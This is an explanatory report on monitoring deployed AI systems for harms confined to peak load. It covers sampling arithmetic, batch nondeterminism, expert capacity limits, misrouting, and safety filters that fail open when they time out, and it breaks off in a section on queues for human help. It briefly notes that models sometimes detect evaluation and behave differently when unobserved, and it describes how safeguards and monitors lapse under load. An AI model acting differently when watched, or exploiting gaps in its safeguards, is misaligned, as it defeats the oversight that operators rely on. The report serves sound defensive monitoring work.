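# Monitoring deployed AI systems for harms that occur only under rare high load

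## How deployed AI systems are monitored and how schedules are set

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system once it is in real use. The system may be a chatbot, a coding assistant, a tool that screens job applicants, or an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Developers also test these systems before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and the same system can respond differently to the same input at different times. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives both facts as reasons to keep measuring a system after release.

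Load is the demand on a system relative to its capacity, and it varies while the system is in service. The capacity may be that of the servers that run the model, the safeguards that screen its inputs and outputs, or the people who step in when a user needs a human. A peak is a period in which load exceeds a stated threshold. Some harms may be nearly absent at ordinary load and appear only during peaks and the backlog they leave. Whether anyone notices such a harm depends heavily on when they look, so the monitoring schedule matters.

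The harm rate is the share of requests in a stated period that end in the harm in question, and it can vary greatly with the period chosen. For example, a hypothetical service runs for a month of 720 hours and receives 10,000 requests in a normal hour. On each of three days, traffic rises to 40,000 requests an hour for two hours. Those six peak hours bring 240,000 of the month's 7,380,000 requests, or about 3.3%. During the peaks 0.5% of responses are harmful, and outside them none are. The resulting 1,200 harmful responses make a harm rate of 0.5% over the peak hours and about 0.016%, or one in 6,150, over the month.

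### Layers of monitoring

Operators have roughly five ways to find out how a deployed system behaves. Counts cover all traffic, and an automated judge can also cover all of it. Human review covers a sample, user reports cover whatever users choose to report, and test prompts cover no real traffic.

The counts are the same as for any online service: requests per minute, response times, errors, refusals, and handovers to a human. Software teams kept them long before modern AI, and Rao and colleagues place the spread of DevOps, the practice of building automated quality checks into the whole life of a program, at around 2008. Because the counts include every request, they show a surge in traffic at once. They usually miss harmful answers, because an answer that arrives quickly and without an error message is counted as a success whatever its content. The counts are also complete only if the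 logs arrive intact, and practitioners told NIST of difficulties with logging where a system's parts run on many separate machines.

An automated judge is a model or classifier that labels responses as harmful or not. It can run on every response, or on only some if the computing cost is too high. When the harm is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false. Suppose a judge runs on the invented service for the whole month, catches all 1,200 harmful responses and wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. Staff then receive about 8,600 flags, of which 14% are real. Most operators would welcome a judge that accurate, but staff would still need about 286 hours to review the flags at two minutes each.

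Human review is so slow that it can realistically cover only a sample of responses. Reading 1% of the invented service's traffic for the month, at the same two minutes per response, would take 2,460 hours, or about fifteen people working full time. Operators also need reviewers' labels to measure how often the automated judge errs, but Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, describe correct labels for live traffic as often delayed, costly or missing.

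Test prompts avoid the labelling problem because the people who write them know in advance what a good answer looks like. An operator might re-run a fixed set every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Each run measures the system's condition only at that moment, so a run at three in the morning tests it with whatever spare capacity it has then. The results may also transfer poorly to ordinary use, since models have sometimes detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently when they are not.

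User and incident reports are the best layer of monitoring for revealing harms that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often harms occur. One participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy to answer. Others complained that incident monitoring depends on which incidents reach the news. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) noted that AI incidents were then recorded only through voluntary programmes, without the mandatory reporting that some other industries have.

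Stein and Dunlop also map who holds which information. Cloud companies and model developers act as hosts, other companies build applications on the hosted models, and people use those applications or are affected by them. The host probably has the best record of server load, while the application company has the complaints and the conversations. Finding out whether complaints cluster in busy hours requires both, and in many arrangements no single party has them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, argue for connecting such records, for instance by feeding checks made while a model is producing an answer into long-term tracking of incidents and impacts.

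### Finding a harm and measuring it

Detection means finding at least one case of a harm, while estimation means measuring how often the harm occurs. People planning monitoring can easily confuse the two, though detection and estimation need samples of very different sizes.

Take a random sample of $n$ responses from a period in which the harm rate is $p$. The chance that it contains at least one harmful response is

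$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the peaks of the invented service, $p$ is 0.005, so a sample of 598 responses drawn from the peaks has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful response. Reading the sample takes perhaps 20 hours. But it contains only about three harmful responses on average, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is about 0.57 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 responses by the standard formula, roughly thirty times as many.

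These figures hold only if reviewers already know to sample from the peaks and recognise every harmful response they read. Even if 598 responses from a period contain no harm, the true rate in that period could still be as high as 0.5% at the same 95% level, and the sample gives no information about hours outside it.

Whether a team needs to detect a harm or estimate its rate depends on what it plans to do next. One confirmed case of a serious harm may be enough to justify a new safeguard, but finding out whether the safeguard then cut the harm by half requires estimating the rate, which takes more monitoring.

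### The decisions in a schedule

A monitoring schedule sets what to check, when and how often to check it, and which staff or software does the checking. Cost, privacy and reviewer capacity constrain nearly every part of it.

Harm rates can be calculated per hour, request, conversation or agent run. Hours are the easiest unit to use because the counts are already hourly, but an hour with 40,000 requests then counts no more than an hour with 10,000. Requests suit harms contained in a single response. Harms that build up over many exchanges are better checked by whole conversation, which means storing and linking more of what a person wrote. The unit also changes the rate. If every conversation on the invented service had ten requests, a harm in 0.5% of peak requests could affect anywhere from 0.5% of peak conversations, if the harmful responses were concentrated in as few conversations as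 possible, to 5%, if each was in a different one. An agent run, meaning everything an agent does on one task, is harder to classify because it may last for hours, beginning in a quiet period and ending in a peak, and someone has to decide which period it belongs to. Workshop participants singled out long agent tasks as a strain on monitoring resources.

The simplest schedule is fixed sampling, which runs checks at set times or at a constant rate, whatever the load. Event-driven sampling starts or increases when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and the signal and threshold together are called the trigger. Fixed sampling is easier to staff and budget for, but it doesn't target the hours when the system is under strain. The time available for sampling also depends on how long the operator keeps its records. An operator that deletes conversations after three days to protect its users has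 three days to notice a peak and sample from it.

The aim of monitoring should determine the sample size, as in the calculation above. In practice, the budget probably often comes first, and the operator then needs to work out what a given number of reviews can reveal. Participants told NIST that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that requiring a human in the loop adds to that cost. Review capacity is also harder to expand than computing capacity. An operator can often rent more servers within minutes, but reviewers need to be hired and trained, and participants reported trouble with both.

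The choice of judge affects privacy, because a classifier that returns a label exposes less of a conversation than an employee who reads it. Users may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Chan and colleagues, in work cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help a third party identify the user. Researchers studying load need to know when each request arrived, but they could probably reduce this risk by storing a coarse label such as "peak" or "normal" with each sampled response and discarding the exact time.

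Last, somebody has to decide which findings prompt which actions. That requires a baseline, a threshold for deviations from it, and a person with the authority to act. Participants in the workshops asked whether performance baselines existed and who could act on a finding, and they stressed the need for deviation thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. One said it was unclear what the plan is after monitoring finds an anomaly. Speed also matters, because if peaks last two hours and the team reviews its samples once a week, monitoring can help the team prepare for the next peak but cannot help it shorten the current one.

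### The NIST review and the question of cadence

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., cited above) is a broad survey of what practitioners find difficult about monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal agency staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of a wider consortium. (The publication gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) In parallel, the team reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations until it had 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

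The resulting scheme has six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring measures whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring measures whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of people's interactions with the system. Security monitoring checks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring checks for departures from laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring checks for broad effects on human flourishing.

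In this scheme, load is an operational measurement, but a harm that appears only at peak load would fall under functionality, human factors or security. An organisation that assigned each category to a different team could collect both kinds of evidence and never compare them. The operational and compliance categories also drew smaller shares of the workshop statements and the literature than the other categories did. The survey's closest discussion of load concerns keeping human review in step with a steadily growing number of users, and it does not cover short surges.

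The survey reports no agreement on timing. Participants asked what the right cadence is, whether "continuous" means literally continuous, and whether time, events or both should set the schedule. In the literature, Berglund also asks what should trigger a new evaluation and when re-evaluation may stop. NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, highlights the right cadence as one of five open questions.

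The workshop quotations are anonymous and near-verbatim, taken from notes, and the attendees had an interest in monitoring. The quotations are good evidence that practitioners in spring 2025 had no shared rule for when to monitor, but weaker evidence that no workable rule exists. Kemell and colleagues, whom the survey cites on this point, suggest that relevant research may exist under other names, and other fields have long had to sample quantities that surge at irregular intervals.

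### What AI companies disclose

Published accounts of monitoring by AI companies tend to describe tools. Tamkin and colleagues describe Anthropic's Clio, which produces aggregated findings about how people use the company's models without releasing individual conversations. They acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a monitoring system stays entirely inside the organisation that runs it, with other privacy safeguards around it. Baker and colleagues study monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They expect that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", in the form of slower or slightly weaker models, to keep this reasoning readable. Stein and Dunlop reported in 2024 that some application providers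 were already scanning chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers.

Rao and colleagues do not report what share of traffic any company checks, or how often. Participants said that companies generally disclose little because much of the relevant information is proprietary and they have little incentive to report incidents. Klyman, writing on acceptable-use policies, finds little public information even about what developers do when users break their rules. An outsider would need a company's sampling rate, its sampling times and the error rate of its judge to estimate the chance that its monitoring would catch a harm confined to six hours in a month.

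### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 72 covers the monitoring of high-risk systems, those that the Act treats as a significant danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to write a monitoring plan and set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The system must "actively and systematically" gather and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime. The article sets no interval or sample size and does not refer to load or peak conditions. A provider that checked a thousand responses on the first of every month might meet these requirements as well as one that checked every busy hour, unless a regulator read "systematically" more strictly.

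A binding template for monitoring plans might have filled the gap. The European Commission was originally required to adopt one by 2 February 2026, under wording preserved on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this requirement. The Commission must now issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. The template is no longer binding, but the duty to keep a monitoring system and a plan remains, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Makers of products that already have monitoring plans under older EU safety law, such as medical devices, may add the new elements to those plans if the protection is equivalent.

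Sources disagree about when Article 72 starts to apply. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing trade association Leaseurope, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise marks a postponement from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, lists the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as applying to providers of product-embedded systems since 2 August 2026. Both accounts could be right. Article 72 is in Chapter IX of the Act, while the requirements that providers must measure their systems against are in Chapter III, so the duty to monitor might have begun before those requirements did. If so, providers would have little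 to measure compliance against until the later dates. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a cautious provider would want a lawyer's view.

Separate rules govern general-purpose models, the large models on which others build applications. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission starts enforcing them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting said, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had about 5 to 15 providers in mind.

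Measure 3.5 of the code commits signatories to "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. It lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logs, but sets no frequency for any of them. Elsewhere, the code requires signatories to reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. They must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which they may define by time, user access or the computing power used to run the model, among other things. Signatories could therefore choose a trigger based on traffic, but the code does not require one.

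The code comes close to addressing load in its second recital, where signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available when a model is running, since these can affect how well safeguards work. That is one way a harm could depend on load, but recitals only give background, and Measure 3.5 does not require a check at busy times. The rule on early reassessment might help a little more. A signatory must act before the 12 months are up if its safeguards have become materially less effective, and safeguards that fail at peak load could well qualify, though the provider would first have to know that they fail.

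## What counts as a harm confined to high load

A monthly average, such as the invented service's one harmful response in 6,150, cannot show whether the harm has anything to do with load. To find out, an operator has to treat the harm rate as a function of load. Write $L$ for load and $h(L)$ for the probability that a request arriving at load $L$ ends in the harm. An hour with $N$ requests then produces, on average,

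$$N \times h(L)$$

harmful responses. When a surge in traffic causes the peak, $N$ is larger by definition. Whether $h(L)$ is also larger is a separate question.

### Constant, rising and peak-only rates

If $h(L)$ is the same at every load, busy hours bring more harms only because they bring more requests, and monitoring at any hour would give the right rate. If the invented service's 1,200 harmful responses followed this pattern, a normal hour would have 1.6 of them on average and a peak hour 6.5. An employee watching the complaints would see them quadruple during peaks and might blame the servers, but the six peak hours would account for only 39 of the 1,200 cases.

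The harm may instead also occur at normal load and become more common as load rises. If the rate were 0.01% in normal hours and 0.2% in peaks, the service would have nearly the same monthly total, with 714 cases outside the peaks and 480 inside them. A team that monitored only normal hours would find this harm but badly underestimate its rate in peaks.

A peak-only harm has a rate near zero below some threshold $T$ and a much higher one above it. For the invented service,

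$$h(L) \approx \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le T \\ 0.005 & \text{if } L > T. \end{cases}$$

A team that monitored only quiet hours would find none of these harms, no matter how many responses it read. The definition also covers harms during the backlog after a peak, because a queue, most obviously one for human help, can outlast the surge that caused it.

"Near zero" needs a numerical threshold. If the threshold is a hundredth of the peak rate, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 normal-hour responses without finding a harmful one to show at the 95% level that the normal-hour rate is below it. At two minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours. Few operators will pay for this, so they will often be unable to tell a harm that occurs only at peak load from one whose rate rises very steeply with load. The difference probably doesn't matter much for planning a schedule, because the normal-hour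 rate is close enough to zero if no sample the operator could afford to review would contain a case.

### Outages, drift and random errors

During an outage, the system returns errors or nothing at all. Heavy load is a common cause, and a missing answer can harm someone who relied on the service for urgent advice. If the harm being monitored is a missing answer, an outage caused by overload is a peak-only harm. Such outages appear in the ordinary counts and can be found without sampling, but cases in which the system appears to work are more difficult.

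Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour over weeks or months, for example because its developer updated the model or its users changed. A harm rate that has drifted upwards stays up when traffic falls, whereas a peak-only harm should disappear once the peak and its backlog are over and return with the next peak. An operator therefore needs to observe several peaks to tell the two apart. Daily tests help detect drift. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark that re-tests current models every day, found small day-to-day fluctuations in accuracy over the second half of August 2026 and no consistent upward or downward trend for any model. The fluctuations were large enough to change rankings. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. The published scores do not include load figures, so it is unknown whether load contributed to these changes.

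Rare random outputs are different again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and once in a while they produce a bad answer at any load. Timing can help to separate these from peak-only harms even when there are few cases. Peaks contain 3.3% of the invented service's requests, so if load made no difference, the chance that three independent cases would all fall in peaks is about 1 in 29,000. The calculation is valid only if staff searched all hours equally. If they looked mainly at peaks, they would find most cases there whatever the cause. (Estimating the rate of rare random outputs is a sampling problem of its own, closely related to stratified sampling.)

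### Capacity lost at normal traffic

Load is relative to capacity, so it can rise while traffic stays the same. If half of a service's servers fail during normal traffic, the remaining half face double the load. A harm that results counts as peak-only, even though a traffic chart would show nothing unusual. If traffic quadruples and the operator quadruples its servers in time, the servers are not in a peak, but the human reviewers may well be overloaded.

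Part of a service can also be overloaded while the service's total load is normal. Suppose the example service runs on ten groups of servers, each able to handle 1,500 requests an hour. In a normal hour it receives 10,000 requests, or 67% of its total capacity. If a faulty setting sends 2,500 of those requests to one group, that group is at 167% of its capacity, though the total load is unchanged.

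*Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reports that users of the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model had elevated error rates and degraded service for about two hours across two incidents on 12 and 13 January 2026. A configuration mismatch between servers caused the load balancer (the software that shares requests out among servers) to distribute traffic unevenly and overload some of them. The notice does not mention unusual demand. It also gives no information about the content of the model's answers, so the only documented harms are the errors and degraded service.

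An operator that defined peaks by total traffic would probably have classified those two hours as normal, and any harmful answers in them would have looked like evidence against a link with load. Defining peaks by queue length or waiting time at each group of servers avoids this mistake.

### A crisis that changes the questions

A public emergency changes what people ask as well as how many of them ask. Suppose 1% of the hypothetical service's normal-hour requests are about earthquake safety, and 2% of the answers to those requests are dangerously wrong, whatever the load. All other answers are fine. If an earthquake then causes the load peaks and raises the share of earthquake questions to 25%, the harm rate rises 25-fold, from 0.02% in normal hours to 0.5% in the peaks, even though load has not affected any answer.

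Questions about a new event are also harder for a model than the questions it usually gets, because its training data ends before the event. On an older developer documentation page, Microsoft gives the example of a GPT-4 Turbo preview model that was likely to name Jacinda Ardern as New Zealand's prime minister after she had left office. A model without access to current news would make the same kind of mistake about a closed bridge or a contaminated water supply, even when load is low.

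Whether a crisis harm counts as peak-only depends on how one reads "probability per request". If it means the probability across all requests that arrive, the harm may qualify, because its rate is much higher in peaks. But a particular question would get the same bad answer at low load, so the harm doesn't qualify if the probability is measured for that question alone. The second reading is more useful, since it separates problems that extra capacity would fix from those it wouldn't. The distinction matters less for finding the harm, because a sample drawn from the peaks would include the earthquake answers under either reading.

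### Running the same prompts at low and high load

An operator can separate the effects of load from those of content by running the same prompts at low load and at high load, then comparing the two answers to each prompt. Both runs must use the same model version and settings. Any outside information the system looks up must also be the same, since a search made a week after an earthquake returns better facts than one made during it.

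Only the prompts whose label changes contribute to the result. If $n$ prompts go through both runs, $b$ of them have a harmful answer only at high load and $c$ only at low load, the estimated effect of load on the harm rate is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If 55 of 10,000 answers change for the worse under high load and 5 change for the better, the effect is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 points. Some labels will change by chance, so the operator should also run the low-load condition twice and count how many answers change label between the two runs.

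Taking prompts from normal hours and from peaks, and running each set at both low and high load, gives four combinations, which are enough to distinguish the main explanations. The figures below continue the earthquake example. In the last row, earthquake questions get harmful answers 2% of the time at high load and never at low load.

| Explanation | Normal-hour prompts, low load | Normal-hour prompts, high load | Peak prompts, low load | Peak prompts, high load |
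|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load alone | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Content alone | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Content and load together | 0% | 0.02% | 0% | 0.5% |

Live monitoring provides data for only the first and last columns, where the three explanations look almost the same. Filling in the middle columns requires running the test. Under the stricter reading, only the first and third rows describe peak-only harms.

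Producing a realistic high load is the difficult part. Flooding the live service would put users at risk, so the operator would normally use a copy. The copy must have the same safeguards, routing rules and time limits as the original, or the test will miss any harm that arises from them. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) recommends testing the exact configuration that users will get, and includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as controls. If load changes answers to the control questions as often as answers to safety prompts, the effect is general instability that isn't specific to safety.

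### Batch size and numerical results

A server usually groups requests into batches because the chips work more efficiently that way, and the batches are larger at higher load. The size of a batch often affects individual answers, although in principle it shouldn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the standard account of the problem.

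Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, add numbers in different orders at different batch sizes to save time. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

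Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. At the temperature used, zero, the model always takes the most probable token and should give the same answer every time, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels and 42 after some improvement.

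None of this shows harm or gives any reason to expect that larger batches make answers worse. Some of the changes in the order of addition occur when batches are very small, because the kernels then split up the work to keep the chip busy. Only a test can show whether the different answers produced under load are also more dangerous.

Kadadekar's paper comes closest to such a test. In its first study, three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters received the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, all at temperature zero. The label assigned by automated scoring changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of control questions. A reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were refusals worded differently. This correction lowered the rate to about 0.16%.

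A larger study of 15 models found rates between 0% and 2.39%, and safety answers did not generally change more often than control answers. Changes from complying to refusing, the safer direction, outnumbered changes from refusing to complying by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 suspect prompts from the first study on standard software, 22 labels changed. None changed with batch-invariant kernels, which is strong evidence that batch arithmetic caused those 22 changes.

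A further study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the response to a given request. It found no overall effect, but it could have detected only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, so a harm rate of 0.5%, like the invented service's, would be far too small to detect. Of the 31 changes it recorded, 28 were in the unsafe direction. That proportion is worrying, but 31 is a small number, and the study could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

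These results show that batch size can change whether a small model refuses a harmful request, but they do not give a harm rate for a deployed system. The prompts came from test sets, the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and a single reviewer made the most important correction. As of October 2026, no company or researcher appears to have published a harm rate for live traffic broken down by load.

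### Capacity limits in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch. In a common arrangement, a batch of $M$ tokens shared among $N$ experts gives each expert room for

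$$K = \frac{\gamma M}{N}$$

tokens, where the capacity factor $\gamma$ sets how much room there is. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and $\gamma = 1.5$, each expert takes 150. If the router picks the same expert for 300 tokens, that expert drops 150 of them, and they usually pass on to the next layer without its processing.

Such a capacity limit fits the pattern of a peak-only harm because it takes effect only above a threshold. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), which applies these limits to models in use, notes that an expert discards tokens only when it receives more than its capacity. The limit also allows other people's requests to affect a user's answer, since their tokens compete for the same expert capacity. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats this as a security weakness that an attacker could exploit to learn what another user wrote.

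In the formula above, however, an expert's capacity grows with the batch, so a batch twice as large with the same mix of topics drops the same share of tokens. Experts fill up when the mix is uneven. A crisis in which thousands of people ask nearly the same question might produce an uneven mix, but this is conjecture. In a system with a fixed limit per expert, a larger batch could drop a larger share of tokens even if the mix stayed the same.

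Dropping tokens measurably reduces model quality. In *MegaBlocks* (2022), adding experts to a small language model lowered its prediction error on held-out text by 0.15 with a tight capacity limit and by 0.26 when no tokens were dropped. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that models with 16 to 32 experts commonly drop about 15% of tokens, and that some layers with hundreds of experts drop more than 40%. Both papers compared designs under research conditions, without varying user traffic. The mechanism and some loss of quality are therefore well documented, but no public evidence connects dropped tokens to harmful answers during a peak. Operators can also avoid the problem by using software that drops no tokens.

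### Misrouting and Anthropic's 2025 postmortem

Large services run several pools of servers with different settings, and a router decides which pool gets each request. A request that goes to the wrong pool may get a worse answer. Load could cause this directly, if a pool is full and the router sends its excess requests to one poorly suited to them, or indirectly, if the changes engineers make to balance load send requests to the wrong pool.

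Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes the best-documented case. On 5 August, a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

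The effects were also concentrated among particular users. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted during the period. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's had almost none, so a test run on either platform could easily have found nothing.

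Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A faulty server setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or caused obvious errors in code. The third bug was in the compiler, which translates a model's operations into chip instructions. It made a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. It was hard to reproduce because its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on.

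The postmortem documents faults concentrated in time and worse answers from Claude, but it does not document harm caused by demand, and it reports no injury or dangerous output. Anthropic says that it "never reduce[s] model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." No outside body has checked this claim, but nothing in the published timeline contradicts it. The jump in misrouting followed a configuration change, and the postmortem does not report traffic for the worst hour. The compiler bug is closer to a load effect, because load influences batch size, but there is no information on whether the affected batch sizes were typical of busy periods.

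The case is still useful evidence about monitoring. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints until late in the month. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

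### Fallback to smaller models

When a service is close to its limit, an operator may use less computation per answer rather than respond slowly. Software measures the queue or the waiting time and, once this crosses a set level, sends some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised one, meaning a copy that stores its numbers less precisely. If the substitute is more likely to give a harmful answer, the harm rate jumps at that level. On the invented service, sending 20% of peak requests to a substitute that gives harmful answers 2.5% of the time would be enough to produce the 0.5% peak rate.

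Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, list several ways in which providers may save computing power at busy times, including falling back to quantised models, shortening the user's prompt and choosing words from a reduced vocabulary. To look for traces of such measures, they sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question, about batteries and light bulbs, ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632 out of 1, with no drift over the three months. They attributed about 20% of the variation between time points to daily and weekly cycles, which together changed the score by up to 0.14, and suggested server load as a possible cause.

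The evidence for these cycles is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. As described, the analysis tested about 87 frequencies separately at the 5% level, so roughly four should have passed by chance, and six passed. The total variation also looks much like noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would scatter by about 0.082 with no cycles, and the published figures imply an actual scatter of about 0.083. Even if the cycles are real, load may not be the cause. Tschisgale and Wulff had no measurements of load and acknowledge that they have not shown a cause. They propose running the same test on a locally hosted model, where other people's traffic cannot interfere.

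Fallback is therefore a plausible route to harm, though no case has been published. Operators can check it more easily than the other routes if they record which model produced each answer.

### Safeguards that time out

Many services pass prompts and answers through a separate filter that looks for harmful content. The filter has its own servers and capacity, and the main system waits a limited time for a result. If the time runs out, the system can be designed to "fail open", letting the request through unchecked, or "fail closed", blocking it.

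Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its Azure OpenAI service describes a system that lets requests through unfiltered if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. The response still carries the standard success code, but a separate field contains an error message indicating that no filtering took place. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. Developers who check only the success code will count an unfiltered answer as a normal one.

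Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes similar behaviour. If Model Armor, Google's filter, is temporarily unreachable or has an error, the platform skips screening and continues. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses. A missing settings template, however, makes the request fail. Other software can respond differently when the same filter fails. LiteLLM, which passes requests on to various models, by default blocks a request when Model Armor returns a network or quota error, although users can change this. In API7's similar commercial software, the operator's failure settings likewise determine what happens in most such cases, according to its documentation.

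A safety filter that times out under load is probably the clearest way for a harm to occur only at peak. Suppose a service's model gives harmful answers to 1% of peak requests, and the filter catches all of them when it runs. The filter can screen 20,000 responses an hour. In a normal hour it has 10,000 to screen and keeps up. In a peak hour it has 40,000, so half of them time out. If the system fails open, meaning it sends responses the filter hasn't screened, 0.5% of the responses users receive in that hour are harmful. The model behaves no worse than before, so testing it alone would miss the problem, as would testing the whole service on a quiet day.

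The vendors' documents establish the mechanism but do not report how often filters time out, whether timeouts cluster at peak load, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. Lost records could also hide such cases if the logging system is under the same strain as the filter.

Failing closed would stop the 1,200 harmful responses in the example, but the service would have to refuse 120,000 peak requests, or 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. During an emergency, some of the people making those harmless requests may urgently need an answer. But the refusals would at least show up in the error counts, unlike the unfiltered answers.

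## When requests for human help outrun the people answering

A cautious AI system can stop and request help from a person instead of refusing whatever it cannot check. For example, a driverless car may request permission to cross a junction, and an AI agent may wait for approval before it spends money. This usually works well for a single copy, because a helper is nearly always free. But many copies share the same helpers, and an event that one copy can't handle is likely to affect others at the same time. If hundreds of them request help within a few minutes, most have to wait, which can itself be dangerous if, for example, a car waiting in a junction blocks an ambulance.

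Tests of a single copy of an AI system will miss this problem, because the copy asks for help when it should, gets an answer within seconds and passes. The failure depends on the ratio of requests to people answering them, so a developer can find it only by running many copies at once or simulating their requests.

### A queue with forty helpers

Suppose that forty people answer requests from a fleet of AI systems, and that each request takes one person 30 seconds. They can answer 80 requests a minute. Requests normally arrive at 40 a minute, so half of their time is free. If the systems send requests independently, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3. A minute with more than 80 requests would then be over six standard deviations above the average, which is rare enough to ignore.

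The requests stop being independent when they have a common cause. Say a power cut raises arrivals to 120 a minute for one hour. The queue grows by 40 a minute, and at the end of the hour it holds

$$(120-80)\times 60 = 2{,}400$$

requests. A request that joins at that moment waits 2,400/80 = 30 minutes. When arrivals fall back to 40 a minute, the helpers clear only 40 more requests a minute than they receive, so the queue takes another hour to disappear.

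| Minutes since the surge began | Arrivals per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 120 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | Fall from 120 to 40 | 2,400 | 30 minutes |
| 90 | 40 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
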